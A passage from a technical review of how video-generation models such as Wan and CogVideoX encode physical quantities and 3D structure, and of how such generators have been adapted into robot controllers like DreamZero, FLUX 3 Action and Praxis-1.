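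Newer systems trained with physics in mind score higher. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), from the Awomo-WM Team, describes a generator of about 30 billion parameters trained on clips chosen for their physical interactions. The captions listed contacts and changes of shape in order, and described camera movement separately from object movement. In a September 2026 comparison of 17 models, the generator scored highest at 45.5, 2.8 points ahead of Cosmos3-Super.

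A different benchmark, PhyGround, uses vision-language models trained to judge physics. *PhiZero* (Shang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a physics score of 2.90 for Wan 2.2, 2.85 for the closed Veo 3.1 and about 2.55 for two versions of LTX-Video. The mistakes can be basic. In one of the paper's examples, the smaller Wan 2.2 shows a tennis ball hitting a rubber duck, and the duck doesn't move.

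### Running the generator backwards

To probe a video generator for physics, researchers need its activations on videos known to be physically possible or impossible. Esmati and colleagues ran the sampler in reverse to estimate the path by which the model would have generated each video, rather than adding random noise, as DIFT does with pictures.

In the notation used for Wan, where $t=0$ is pure noise and $t=1$ is a clean latent, a normal generation step is

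$$z_{t+\Delta}=z_t+\Delta\,u_\theta(z_t,t).$$

Undoing this step exactly would require the velocity at $z_t$, which is the point the researcher is trying to find. Esmati and colleagues use the velocity at the known end of the step:

$$z_t\approx z_{t+\Delta}-\Delta\,u_\theta(z_{t+\Delta},t+\Delta).$$

A hundred such steps turn a real video's latent into noise. Generating from that noise reproduces the original video with minor flaws.

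Halfway along the path, the team averaged each layer's activations over all patches and trained a linear classifier to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The clips came from two benchmarks, IntPhys and InfLevel, whose impossible events include an object disappearing behind a screen or passing through something solid. The small Wan model, with 1.3 billion parameters, averaged 81.27 per cent, compared with 71.36 per cent for V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, which learns by predicting abstract representations of a video's hidden parts rather than their pixels. CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B also beat all four non-generative networks tested.

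The same probe scored 50 per cent, chance level, on the autoencoder's latents. The transformer must therefore process the latents in a way that makes plausibility easy to read. The probe was most accurate on the middle and later layers, with a peak at layer 22 of 30 for Wan.

The generators did only about as well as the other networks on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras. Every model scored between about 55 and 68 per cent.

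Esmati and colleagues also found that retracing the path in 20 steps instead of 100 cut the probe's accuracy on Wan from 82 to 57 per cent, even though the reconstructed video still looked right. They conclude that physical information belongs to the exact path from noise to video. A simpler explanation is that coarse steps give the network latents unlike those it was trained on. The next study supports this explanation, because it found plenty of physical information without retracing the path.

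### Reading speed, momentum and gravity

A classifier that separates possible from impossible clips might be detecting something much vaguer than a physical quantity. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, therefore tried to recover numerical values of physical quantities from the activations of three open-weight models, Wan 2.1 (14 billion parameters), CogVideoX-1.5 (5 billion) and Open-Sora 2.0 (11 billion). They used a physics simulator to render 200 videos each of a rolling ball, two colliding balls and a ball in flight, with a different strength of gravity for each flight. They added noise to each video, gave the model the clean first frame and an empty prompt, and recorded the activations from one pass.

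The probe was a ridge regression. For video $i$ with true value $q_i$ and activations $h_i$, it finds the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\big(q_i-w^\top h_i-b\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|^2 .$$

The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of inputs and only 200 videos could fit almost anything. The score on held-out videos is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(q_i-\hat q_i)^2}{\sum_i(q_i-\bar q)^2},$$

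where $\hat q_i$ is the prediction and $\bar q$ the average true value. A perfect probe scores 1. One that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

These are the results with equal amounts of signal and noise. Except in the last row, the probe read only the patches on and just around the objects.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
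| Speed of the rolling ball | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Launch angle | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Strength of gravity | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Total momentum of two balls | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Angle between the balls' paths before impact | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Gravity, read from all patches together | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

In the gravity rows, the information is concentrated in the patches around the ball. These make up only 1 to 2 per cent of the total, yet averaging over all the patches nearly hides the signal. As a check, the team probed equally large regions on the opposite side of the frame and got much worse results. Total momentum, a property of the whole scene, is an exception, and the probe read it better from all patches (0.82 for Wan and 0.90 for CogVideoX).

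The network also combines information over time. No single frame shows how strong gravity is, and a probe given one frame's pixels predicted it no better than chance. A probe given one frame of the clean latent reached an $R^2$ of at most 0.12, while probes given the activations at the same position reached between 0.41 and 0.81. In the collision videos, activations from before the impact contained information about the balls' speeds afterwards. The network receives the whole noisy clip at once, including the part after the collision, so this result doesn't show that it can predict the outcome from the earlier frames alone.

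To test whether the probes relied on details of one scene, Kneifl and colleagues changed the floor, swapped the ball for a can, moved the camera, or raised the number of colliding balls from two to five. Applied unchanged, the probes mostly failed, with a median $R^2$ of 0.16. Their predictions still rose and fell with the true values, but on the wrong scale. The team then used ten videos from each new scene to fit a new scale and offset, without changing the probes' weights. The median rose to 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only to 0.30 for Open-Sora. The probes did worst with a new camera angle.

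Esmati and colleagues had done a smaller test of this kind with Kang and colleagues' animations of a ball in flight. They recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly from all three generators they tested, and its starting velocity with an $R^2$ of 0.88 for Wan and about 0.99 for the other two.

### Why another study ranked the models differently

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Esmati and colleagues. The generator, LTX-Video, came last on both of the paper's benchmarks when the team used its most powerful probe. V-JEPA came first on one benchmark and VideoMAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, came first on the other, although Kneifl and colleagues cite the paper as finding V-JEPA best.

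The benchmarks were IntPhys 2 and a set of closely matched video pairs called MVP. Like Esmati and colleagues, the team used linear probes on averaged activations. The team also trained small neural networks on the same averages, and attentive probes, which are small transformers that receive the activations of every patch and learn which to combine.

| Benchmark and probe | LTX-Video | V-JEPA | VideoMAE |
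|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys 2, linear | 49.7 | 48.4 | 31.4 |
| IntPhys 2, attentive | 48.4 | 64.7 | 73.9 |
| MVP, linear | 50.2 | 47.5 | 35.8 |
| MVP, attentive | 83.0 | 95.0 | 91.9 |

LTX-Video matches or slightly beats V-JEPA with linear probes but falls behind with more powerful ones. On MVP, the gap was already wide with the small neural networks, where LTX-Video scored 68.6 and V-JEPA 87.7. More than half of the MVP pairs came from InfLevel, which Esmati and colleagues also used, so the choice of probe probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of videos.

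The percentages look lower than those of Esmati and colleagues partly because the scoring is stricter. On IntPhys 2, a probe gets credit for a group of four clips only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which would happen one time in six by chance. When clips were scored individually, the attentive probe was right 64 per cent of the time for LTX-Video, within the range Esmati and colleagues found with linear probes, and 83 per cent of the time for V-JEPA 2. The generator thus looks much the same in both studies, and the more powerful probe mainly raises the other networks' scores.

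Other differences may have put LTX-Video at a disadvantage. Punzo and colleagues used distilled versions of it and gave it 16 frames per clip, while Esmati and colleagues gave it 97. Punzo and colleagues reported each network's best layer, while Esmati and colleagues' main comparison averaged over layers, which lowers the score of any network with weak early layers. The IntPhys 2 test set had only 51 groups of clips, so small gaps there are weak evidence of a real difference. Punzo and colleagues didn't test Wan, the strongest generator in the other study.

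Together, the two studies suggest that a simple probe can extract about as much physical information from video generators as from networks designed for understanding video. An attentive probe can extract more from the video-understanding networks than from LTX-Video, but nobody has yet shown whether the same is true of Wan.

### What a successful probe proves

A probe can show that information is easy to read from a network's activations, but not that the network created it. The autoencoder's latent contains enough to rebuild the video, so it must also contain whatever makes an event impossible. The linear probe's failure on latents means only that the information isn't there in a simple form. The network's only sources of information about a particular ball's speed are the noisy latent and the first frame. The transformer can combine faint traces from many patches and frames, which is a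 real achievement, but it can't add information that its input lacks, contrary to Kneifl and colleagues' description.

Another doubt is that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading out information already in the activations. Researchers check for this with control tasks, in which the probe must learn something that the activations shouldn't help with. Punzo and colleagues retrained their attentive probes on shuffled labels, and LTX-Video's MVP score fell from 84 to 12 per cent. Kneifl and colleagues did the same with their regressions and got an average $R^2$ of −0.06.

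These checks rule out some errors, such as test answers leaking into the training data. They can't rule out a probe that computes plausibility by itself, or one that relies on an irrelevant feature of the impossible clips, because shuffling the labels breaks those links too. Training the same probe on the raw latents or on an untrained network would better test how much the probe contributes.

Altering the videos is a more direct way to test whether a probe relies on irrelevant cues. When Punzo and colleagues shuffled the frames, the score of LTX-Video's attentive probe on MVP fell by 49 points, so the probe relied on the order of events. Shuffling did not change the score of V-JEPA 2.1's attentive probe on IntPhys 2, so that probe evidently used something other than the order of events, although it still needed more than one frame.

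Kneifl and colleagues tested whether the generators use the information that the probes read. They changed the activations, as Chen and colleagues had done in Stable Diffusion, to try to reverse the direction of a rolling ball. They chose 52 random starts from which each model produced a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they pushed one layer's activations towards the pattern that a probe associated with rolling right.

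| Result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball rolls right after the push | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Ball rolls right when the prompt asks for it | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Ball still clearly rolls left after an opposite push | 77% | 50% | 33% |

The push worked better than asking in words, and pushing the opposite way never made the ball roll right, so the activations do influence the motion. However, the intervention also often disrupts the video. In the last row, an opposite push should have left the ball rolling left, but in many clips the tracking software could no longer detect a clear direction.

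The steering probe also differed from the probes that had read speed and gravity well, in that it had separate weights for every patch and moment. It may therefore encode a ball's path across the frame more than a general idea of "rightward". When the team reduced it to a single direction applied everywhere, the video broke down before the ball turned round. They haven't managed to steer other physical quantities, so there is no comparable evidence that the generators use the information about gravity that probes can read from them.

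Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video, to find which layers most affect physical plausibility. In Wan, noise in roughly the first nine layers reduced plausibility the most, although the probes had worked best at layer 22. The layer where a quantity is easiest to read is therefore not necessarily the one that determines the outcome. But noise in an early layer could spoil many things besides physics, and the team used its own probes to measure the loss of plausibility.

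### How a model can encode a quantity and still get it wrong

Kneifl and colleagues point out that their probes read physical states and don't test whether the model has learned the laws that connect them. A network could represent a ball as moving at 10 centimetres a second in one frame and 20 in the next, without anything in it that marks the change as an error. This distinction between states and laws also reconciles the probing results with those of Kang and colleagues, whose models failed when they had to apply a law to unfamiliar conditions.

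Probing and generation also give the network different tasks. In a probing experiment, the network receives a real or simulated video, partly hidden by noise, in which the ball already follows a correct path. When it generates a video, it starts from noise and has to produce the path itself. An early error can then affect the rest of the generation process, and the activations may describe the wrong path quite accurately. Researchers could test this by probing a generator while it makes a physical mistake and checking whether the activations match the faulty video or the correct outcome.

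Training only weakly favours the correct path, because the loss measures how closely predictions match the training videos and adds up errors over the whole frame. If a ball covers 1 per cent of the patches, a bad bounce adds little to the total, while a flickering background adds a lot.

The LikePhys benchmark gives some idea of how weak the preference is. It tests which of two matched simulated videos, one physically possible and one impossible, a model rates as more likely, much as a diffusion classifier compares captions. According to Shang and colleagues, the larger Wan 2.1 was wrong 43.8 per cent of the time, LTX-Video 44.7 and CogVideoX-5B 49.8, where guessing would give 50. Error rates varied widely by subject. The smallest CogVideoX was wrong on only 25 per cent of the pairs about optics but 57 per cent of those about rigid objects, and LTX-Video had nearly the opposite pattern.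 The probing studies used different videos, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with these. Still, a network can evidently contain the information needed to spot an impossible event and yet assign it almost the same likelihood as a normal one.

Later parts of the network may also fail to use what earlier parts have computed. Kneifl and colleagues cite a study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) that traces some physical errors to particular attention components, which determine the motion too early.

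Shang and colleagues built a system called PhiZero, and its results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in choosing what happens next. They trained a vision-language model to take the first frame and a short description of the action and write out the coming changes as a sequence of 256 learned symbols. The small Wan 2.2, fine-tuned with LoRA, then turned the sequence into video. This raised Wan's score on the corrected Physics-IQ from 21.2 to 41.2, while better text prompts alone raised it to 26.6. Extra training data explain part of the gain, since the score was 37.7 without the simulated videos. But most of the improvement remained, so Wan can generate a more realistic outcome when another model has planned it.

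## Can a video generator's weights control a robot?

A video generator such as Wan can't by itself make a robot arm fold a shirt, because it doesn't output motor commands. Researchers have to add a component and train it on recordings of robots at work. The generator then predicts how the scene should change, and the added component works out which movements would produce that change.

Developers more often start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on robot recordings until it can output movements. The result is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Such a model may recognise a shoelace without having learned much about how it moves when pulled. Researchers who start from video generators hope the generators have already learned this from ordinary footage.

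### Reading movements from an unfinished video

*mimic-video* (Pai, Achenbach et al., 2025) attached a small network, the action decoder, to the middle of a video generator. The decoder works a little like the probes that read speed and gravity from activations, except that it outputs a sequence of movements.

The generator receives five recent camera frames, a written instruction, and noise in place of the future frames. In the notation used for Wan, with $t=0$ for pure noise, the team records

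$$h=u_\theta^{(k)}(z_{\text{past}},z_t,c,t),$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent of the future and $(k)$ means that the network stops after layer $k$. Layer 19 worked best, and success rates fell steeply towards the first and last layers.

The decoder is itself a flow-matching network, with 500 million parameters. It starts from random numbers in place of the movements $a$ and refines them step by step:

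$$a_{s+\Delta}=a_s+\Delta\,g_\phi(a_s,q,h,s,t).$$

Here $q$ is the robot's current position, $g_\phi$ is the decoder, and $s$ runs from 0 for noise to 1 for finished commands. The robot carries out a short burst of movements, then the process repeats with new camera frames.

The generator doesn't have to finish the video. In simulated tests, the average success rate was highest at $t=0$, when the future frames were still pure noise and the generator had run only once. Pai and colleagues give two reasons. First, the decoder learned from real footage, so small flaws in a finished generated video can make its output less accurate. Second, when a video is almost clean, the network has little left to change, and its activations contain less information about how the scene will move. A test with real future footage supports the second explanation, because the decoder's error was lowest at about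 $t=0.6$ and rose sharply as the footage became cleaner.

The team tested the system on a robot with two arms and humanlike hands. They recorded 1 hour 33 minutes of demonstrations for sorting packages and 2 hours 14 minutes for putting a tape measure in a box. In the published version, Pai and colleagues report success rates of 92.6 per cent for handing over packages and 72.2 per cent for packing. A VLA they built for comparison scored 60.7 and 22.2 per cent.

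In addition to these short demonstrations, the team used 200 hours of robot video to fine-tune the generator with LoRA. They froze the generator only when they trained the decoder. On a simulated benchmark, the method matched the VLA's best result with a tenth of the demonstrations, but each training update took about 70 times as much computation.

In another experiment, the decoder succeeded almost every time when it received activations from real footage of the task going well, even if the generator had never trained on robot video. It did much worse with the generator's own predictions. Most of the remaining difficulty was therefore in predicting the right future, a weakness that also showed up in the physics tests.

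mimic-video doesn't show an unadvertised capability, however. Its generator was Cosmos-Predict2, an open model with 2 billion parameters that NVIDIA developed for "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the world.

### DreamZero: a robot built on Wan

DreamZero is the clearest case of a video generator turned into a robot controller. Ye, Ge and colleagues at NVIDIA built it from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 that animates still images (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). Alibaba's release documents for Wan 2.1 mention no use in robotics.

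DreamZero is a world action model, which predicts future frames and robot actions together. If $o$ stands for the camera's frames, its task splits into two parts:

$$p(o_{\text{future}},a\mid o_{\text{past}},c,q)=p(o_{\text{future}}\mid o_{\text{past}},c,q)\;p(a\mid o_{\text{past}},o_{\text{future}},q).$$

The first part is video prediction, which Wan already does. The second works out the movements that lead from one frame to the next. mimic-video gives these jobs to two networks, while DreamZero uses one. Ye and colleagues add noise to the video latent and the movements in equal proportion, then train the network to predict both velocities. Apart from a weighting by noise level, the loss is Wan's own with the movements added:

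$$L=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u_\theta([z_t,a_t],o_{\text{past}},c,q,t)-\big([z,a]-[\epsilon_z,\epsilon_a]\big)\big\|^2 .$$

The system predicts a short stretch of video and movement at a time. After the robot moves, real camera frames replace the predicted ones, so errors in the video don't build up from one stretch to the next.

Ye and colleagues trained one version on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling a two-armed robot in homes, shops and offices. They trained another on DROID, a public collection of recordings from a single-armed robot. They then tested both versions in new places and with new objects. The VLAs in the comparison had already been trained on thousands of hours of other robot data.

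| Test | Measure | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed robot, familiar tasks | average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two-armed robot, new tasks | average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Single-armed robot, new tasks | average progress | 49% | 33% |
| Single-armed robot, new tasks | tasks completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

Progress scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks, which makes the first three rows look better than the last, where DreamZero completed 9 of 40 attempts and the best VLA completed 5. The new tasks on the two-armed robot included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin.

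Most failures began in the predicted video, and the robot then carried out the faulty plan. A physical mistake that would only spoil a clip can therefore make a robot move incorrectly.

The conversion took a lot of computation. The team retrained every transformer block for 100,000 steps because LoRA gave worse results. On a single chip, the first version took 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement. Many changes, including cutting the denoising steps from 16 to one, reduced the planning time to 0.15 seconds on NVIDIA's GB200 data-centre chips.

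Ye and colleagues released DreamZero's weights, so later users have less to pay for. They also adapted the two-armed version to a different robot using only 30 minutes of recordings. People may therefore be able to build on a converted content model without the well-equipped laboratory that the first conversion may need.

### FLUX 3: robot control by design

Black Forest Labs, a German company known for its FLUX image generators, announced FLUX 3 in July 2026. The model generates images, video and sound, and its listed abilities include action prediction (Black Forest Labs, *FLUX 3*, 2026). The company had tried two ways of adding action prediction.

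One approach was to train FLUX 3 itself to predict actions. According to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 x mimic*, people's ratings of its videos fell by up to 10 per cent at first but had fully recovered after 3,500 training steps. The company takes this as evidence that one network can both generate video and predict actions. Someone who judged the model only by its videos would therefore see no sign of the new ability.

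The other approach was to follow the design of mimic-video. Black Forest Labs worked with mimic robotics, the company behind that system, to build FLUX-mimic, which adds a small action decoder to FLUX 3. They report that it outperformed earlier VLAs even with FLUX 3 frozen, and did better still when they trained both parts. FLUX 3 takes less than 80 milliseconds to process its input on a high-end consumer graphics card, and the whole robot reacts in 101 milliseconds. The published mimic-video took 470 milliseconds on a data-centre chip.

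These are all company figures. The benchmark comparison with VLAs used 20 trials per model. Audi has tested the robots in its factories, and a manager there praises their handling of soft parts, but the announcement gives no success rates from the production line. According to Robotics 24/7's *mimic robotics introduces FLUX-mimic, bringing frontier Video-Action Models to Audi factory floor*, mimic says some tasks need only 30 minutes of robot data, compared with 30 hours or more for earlier methods.

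FLUX 3's ability to control robots is intended and advertised, so it isn't evidence of what a generator learns by accident. The model's training data included tens of millions of hours of general video, plus hundreds of thousands of hours of people and robots handling objects, which Black Forest Labs chose to prepare it for this kind of work.

### How the downloadable models compare

In September 2026, Black Forest Labs released *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), a robot controller with open weights and 7 billion parameters that predicts video and actions together. Two months later, Runway, which sells video generation to film-makers and other creators, released the weights of a larger world action model, Praxis-1. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 attempts on RoboLab-120, ahead of FLUX 3 Action and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano.

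RoboLab-120 consists of 120 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a named object in a tray. NVIDIA runs the public leaderboard, which lists the same scores that Runway reports. The leaderboard is better evidence than a company's private test, although NVIDIA also enters its own models.

| Model | Built on | Parameters | Success rate | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | Runway's video models | 27.3 billion | 46.2% | about 70 GB |
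| FLUX 3 Action | FLUX 3 | 7 billion | 42.9% | 69 GB |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Cosmos 3 | 16 billion | 36.8% | 40 GB |
| π0.5 | a vision-language model | 3.3 billion | 28.0% | over 8 GB |
| DreamZero | Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | 25.7% | 2 × 80 GB |

The order of the top two is uncertain. If the attempts are independent, two equally good models would differ by at least 3.3 points about one time in ten.

DreamZero, the only entry in the table built on a generator released purely for making content, comes last. It beat π0.5 in Ye and colleagues' own tests, completing 9 of 40 attempts at new tasks while π0.5 completed 3. Those tasks required kinds of movement that DROID doesn't contain. RoboLab-120 mostly requires picking things up and putting them down, which ordinary robot recordings cover well, so knowledge from video may add less. The 2.3-point gap is also small enough to be chance.

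Results from Cosmos 3 suggest that robot data matter a great deal. NVIDIA trained this open model on 348 million videos, 767 million images and 8 million action samples, including robot movements and driving. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* compares two controllers given the same final training on DROID. The one that started from a version trained on the action samples scored 36.8 per cent, and the one that started from the base version scored 28.1 per cent, about the same as π0.5. NVIDIA credits the architecture, but the controllers differed in their earlier training, so the action samples are the likelier cause.

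The pretraining video may not have to show robots. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports that models pretrained on web video placed objects with an average error of 16.1 centimetres, against 16.0 for models pretrained on video of remote-controlled robots. These are also company figures, and both groups first needed fine-tuning on robot actions. An error of 16 centimetres would be too large for many household jobs.

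Robot controllers can also do well without starting from video. By early December 2026, Praxis-1 had dropped to fifth on the leaderboard. AMP1, which uses a language model as an agent, led with 86.0 per cent, and a VLA called BiMind v0.5 scored 49.2. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* tested both kinds of controller with altered scenes and instructions. It found that world action models coped well, and that VLAs such as π0.5 could match them on some tasks but usually needed more varied robot data.

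Few third-party tests on physical robots exist. Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports a blind test by Positronic Robotics on a real arm, in which FLUX 3 Action succeeded in 28 of 30 trials, Cosmos 3 Nano in 27 and π0.5 in 13. AI agents wrote that article and no person checked it before publication, so it is weak evidence. If the figures are right, the two models built on video clearly did better than π0.5, but the difference between those two is too small to show which is better. Runway's announcements show Praxis-1 running on three partner companies' robots but don't give success rates for those robots.

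None of these controllers works on every robot as downloaded. NVIDIA says that each new type of robot needs its own training, and Runway supplies code for fine-tuning Praxis-1, including with LoRA. Smaller models need less powerful hardware but are somewhat less reliable. The 4-billion-parameter Cosmos 3 Edge runs on a computer inside the robot, but it succeeded in only 22.9 per cent of attempts on RoboLab-120.

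### From unadvertised to advertised

A year after Wan 2.1's release in February 2025, Ye and colleagues had made it control robots. By November 2026, two companies known for content generation were offering weights specifically for robot control.

What developers offered changed more than what specialists knew. Researchers had been extracting robot movements from generated video since at least 2023, and NVIDIA had promoted its Cosmos models for robotics from the start. Companies that make content tools have a commercial reason to move into robotics, because robot recordings are expensive and these companies already have video. eWeek's *Nvidia Cosmos 3 Brings Open Weights to Robotics* lists Black Forest Labs, Runway and LTX (maker of the LTX video generators) among the founders of NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition.

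Black Forest Labs now argues that a model that can both make videos and control robots "was never really only a content creation model". This is a fair description of FLUX 3, which the company trained with robots in mind, but it fits Wan less well. Wan needed new inputs and outputs, hundreds of hours of recordings and full retraining before it could control a robot.

An ability can also be advertised for one model but not for a closely related one. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs released the weights of a small image model from the FLUX 3 family. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) presents it as a model for generating and editing images that draws on what FLUX 3 learned from video about "motion and physical dynamics", but lists no use in robotics. If someone made this model part of a robot controller, the capability would count as unadvertised, even though the company sells the same idea under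 another name.

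## Does the ability come from pretraining or from the training that reveals it?

Wan's ability to control a robot clearly depended heavily on the later training. The source of its ability to estimate depth is harder to determine. GenCeption also needed further training, but Wang and colleagues conclude that Wan had already learned about depth by learning to generate video. Other explanations fit the same scores, and they lead to different predictions about which other generators have the ability.

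### Four explanations

If a generator draws accurate depth maps after fine-tuning, the ability could have come from several sources. Generative pretraining may have taught it how far away things are, so that fine-tuning only had to teach it to show distance in shades of grey. Fine-tuning may instead have taught it depth from scratch. The pretraining data may have contained depth maps, in which case the model was trained on the task before fine-tuning. Or the ability may come from another part of the system, such as the network that encodes the prompt.

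| Explanation | What to expect if it is true |
|---|---|
| Generative pretraining built the ability | Frozen activations already contain the answer, and a little fine-tuning works even on scenes unlike the fine-tuning data |
| Fine-tuning built it | A network that starts from random weights learns about as well from the same examples |
| The pretraining data contained the task | Removing depth maps, masks and green screens from the data weakens the ability |
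| Another component supplies it | The ability survives when someone replaces the generator's own weights |

More than one of these can be true at once, and the balance may differ from task to task.

### Fine-tuning without the pretraining

Wang and colleagues tested the fine-tuning explanation by giving Wan's transformer random weights and then training it as usual. It learned almost nothing. When they kept some of the pretrained layers, performance rose with the number kept. The autoencoder and text encoder stayed pretrained throughout, so neither can be the main source of the ability.

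This is a weak baseline, though, because a large transformer with random weights has little chance of learning from a few thousand videos. Almost any visual pretraining would probably have done better, so the test shows that pretraining mattered but not that it had to be generative.

Better evidence comes from scenes that the fine-tuning data hardly covered. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned Wan only on their 7,500 rendered videos of people, then tested it on KITTI's street scenes. The large version's average relative error (AbsRel) was 0.060, compared with 0.059 for Depth Anything 3, which learned from around 200 million frames. A network could learn the grey scale from clips of people, but it is hard to see how it could learn the layout of roads and parked cars from them, even if a few of the backgrounds were streets.

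The choice of fine-tuning data still made a difference. Adding about 580 videos from three public synthetic datasets cut the average error by about a quarter, from 0.122 to 0.094 for the small Wan model and from 0.093 to 0.071 for the large one. If fine-tuning taught only a format, such a small addition shouldn't have helped so much. Some of the gain may still come from learning the format, because landscapes use parts of the grey scale that footage of a nearby person rarely uses.

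### Does the pretraining have to be generative?

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned VideoMAE V2 and V-JEPA, which were pretrained on video but not as generators. All the networks below used the same 7,500 videos, and the scores are averages over Sintel, KITTI and ETH3D.

| Pretrained network | Parameters | AbsRel | δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.6 billion | 0.281 | 0.522 |
| VideoMAE V2 | 0.6 billion | 0.175 | 0.620 |
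| VideoMAE V2 | 1 billion | 0.154 | 0.669 |
| Wan 2.1 | 1.3 billion | 0.122 | 0.858 |
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | 0.093 | 0.907 |

They treat this as suggestive evidence that the generative objective matters, and not just the amount of data or the size of the model. But the comparison controls only the fine-tuning data. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) reports that V-JEPA learned from 2 million videos. Wan learned from billions of images and videos, and its developers spent far more on computing. Wan's final layer also already produces something that the autoencoder can turn into a sharp picture, while V-JEPA was never trained to produce pictures.

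Size probably explains part of the gap too. VideoMAE V2's error fell from 0.175 to 0.154 when its size rose from 0.6 to 1 billion parameters. If that trend continued, a version as large as the small Wan would have an error of about 0.144, which would account for roughly a third of the difference, though this estimate is weak because it relies on only two data points. On KITTI alone, the average errors were close, at 0.099 for the small Wan and 0.105 for VideoMAE V2.

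The V-JEPA in the table is also the 2024 version. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes its successor, which has over a billion parameters and was trained on more than a million hours of video. Nobody seems to have fine-tuned V-JEPA 2 and Wan on the same depth data.

DINOv3 can't be compared on equal terms either. VGGT-Ω, which starts from DINOv3, has an average error of 0.067, slightly better than the best GenCeption's 0.071, but it used nearly 500 times as many depth-training frames. D4RT starts from a billion-parameter VideoMAE V2 network, like the one that scored 0.154 in the table, and reaches 0.082 after training on about 86 million frames. Enough labelled data can apparently make up for a weaker starting network, and Wan's main advantage seems to be that it needs much less of that data.

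#### Reading 3D structure from frozen networks

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, froze each network instead of fine-tuning it, and trained the same small transformer to read its activations from four frames of a video. This probe was trained to estimate the scene's depth, the camera's movement, and the 3D position of every visible point. The generators received an empty text prompt, so the text encoder couldn't have supplied this information.

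On DL3DV, a set of large, cluttered scenes, the average error in the points' positions was 1.05 for the large Wan, 1.58 for V-JEPA and 2.81 for DINOv2, in the paper's units. Fast3R, a network trained to reconstruct scenes in 3D, scored 1.38. Fast3R narrowly beat Wan on the other dataset, CO3Dv2, which was part of Fast3R's training data. The comparison with DINOv2 is a little unfair, because DINOv2 processes each frame separately and the probe has to work out how the frames fit together.

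CogVideoX, an older video generator, scored 1.75 on DL3DV and was also worse than V-JEPA on CO3Dv2, which suggests that learning to generate video is not enough to produce this knowledge. Huang and colleagues also tested Aether, a version of CogVideoX with additional training on 3D tasks. That training reduced the error on DL3DV by about 10 per cent and slightly raised it on CO3Dv2. Wan's error on DL3DV was 40 per cent lower than CogVideoX's without any such training, so the choice of generator mattered more in this comparison than the extra 3D training.

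#### The same data for every method

Englert and Dubbelman ran a controlled comparison, which the other studies lack. They trained small networks with the same architecture on the same videos for 80,000 updates each, changing only the learning method. They then froze the networks and trained a small additional component for each task.

| Pretraining method | ImageNet accuracy | KITTI depth error | Camera rotation accuracy | Point tracking |
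|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 62.2% | 5.91 | 45.2% | 66.0% |
| Filling in hidden parts of images | 42.7% | 7.05 | 86.2% | 70.3% |
| Filling in hidden parts of video | 23.6% | 8.41 | 90.7% | 71.4% |
| V-JEPA | 39.8% | 7.89 | 83.8% | 64.9% |
| Image diffusion | 25.0% | 9.54 | 84.7% | 67.9% |
| Video diffusion | 17.4% | 9.51 | 88.6% | 69.7% |

The diffusion networks were the worst at estimating depth, although GenCeption's results seem to show that this ability comes from diffusion. However, video diffusion came second at estimating camera rotation, far ahead of DINOv2. Generative training on video may therefore be more useful for learning how a view changes than for learning what is in it.

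The study doesn't establish what happened in Wan. Its networks were small and trained without captions. The short training schedule probably also limited their performance, since diffusion transformers usually train for hundreds of thousands or millions of updates. The methods received equal numbers of updates but not equal amounts of computation, because some require more per update.

Tang and colleagues found that a diffusion model beat DINO at matching points between pictures when both were trained on equal data. This result favours generators, but the diffusion model had trained for longer, and matching points is a different skill from naming objects. The evidence as a whole doesn't support a general rule that generators learn more about the visual world than other networks do. Today's generators may do well largely because companies train them on so much more data. Wang and colleagues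 say the commercial value of video generation is one reason developers have been able to scale these models up.

### Were depth maps and masks in the training data?

Wiedemer and colleagues write that nobody explicitly trains video models for perception tasks other than removing noise. But a generator can learn a task from examples that happen to be in its training data. Green-screen footage, for example, may have helped Veo 3 with segmentation.

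Nobody appears to have published a count of the depth maps, masks or similar pictures in a major generator's training data. Even if they are rare, there could be many: if one image in 100,000 were a depth map, a collection of five billion would contain 50,000, about two thirds of the 74,000 rendered images that Marigold learned from. Computer vision papers and websites often show a photograph and its depth map side by side, which could teach a model how the two correspond, whereas a depth map by itself teaches only what depth maps look like.

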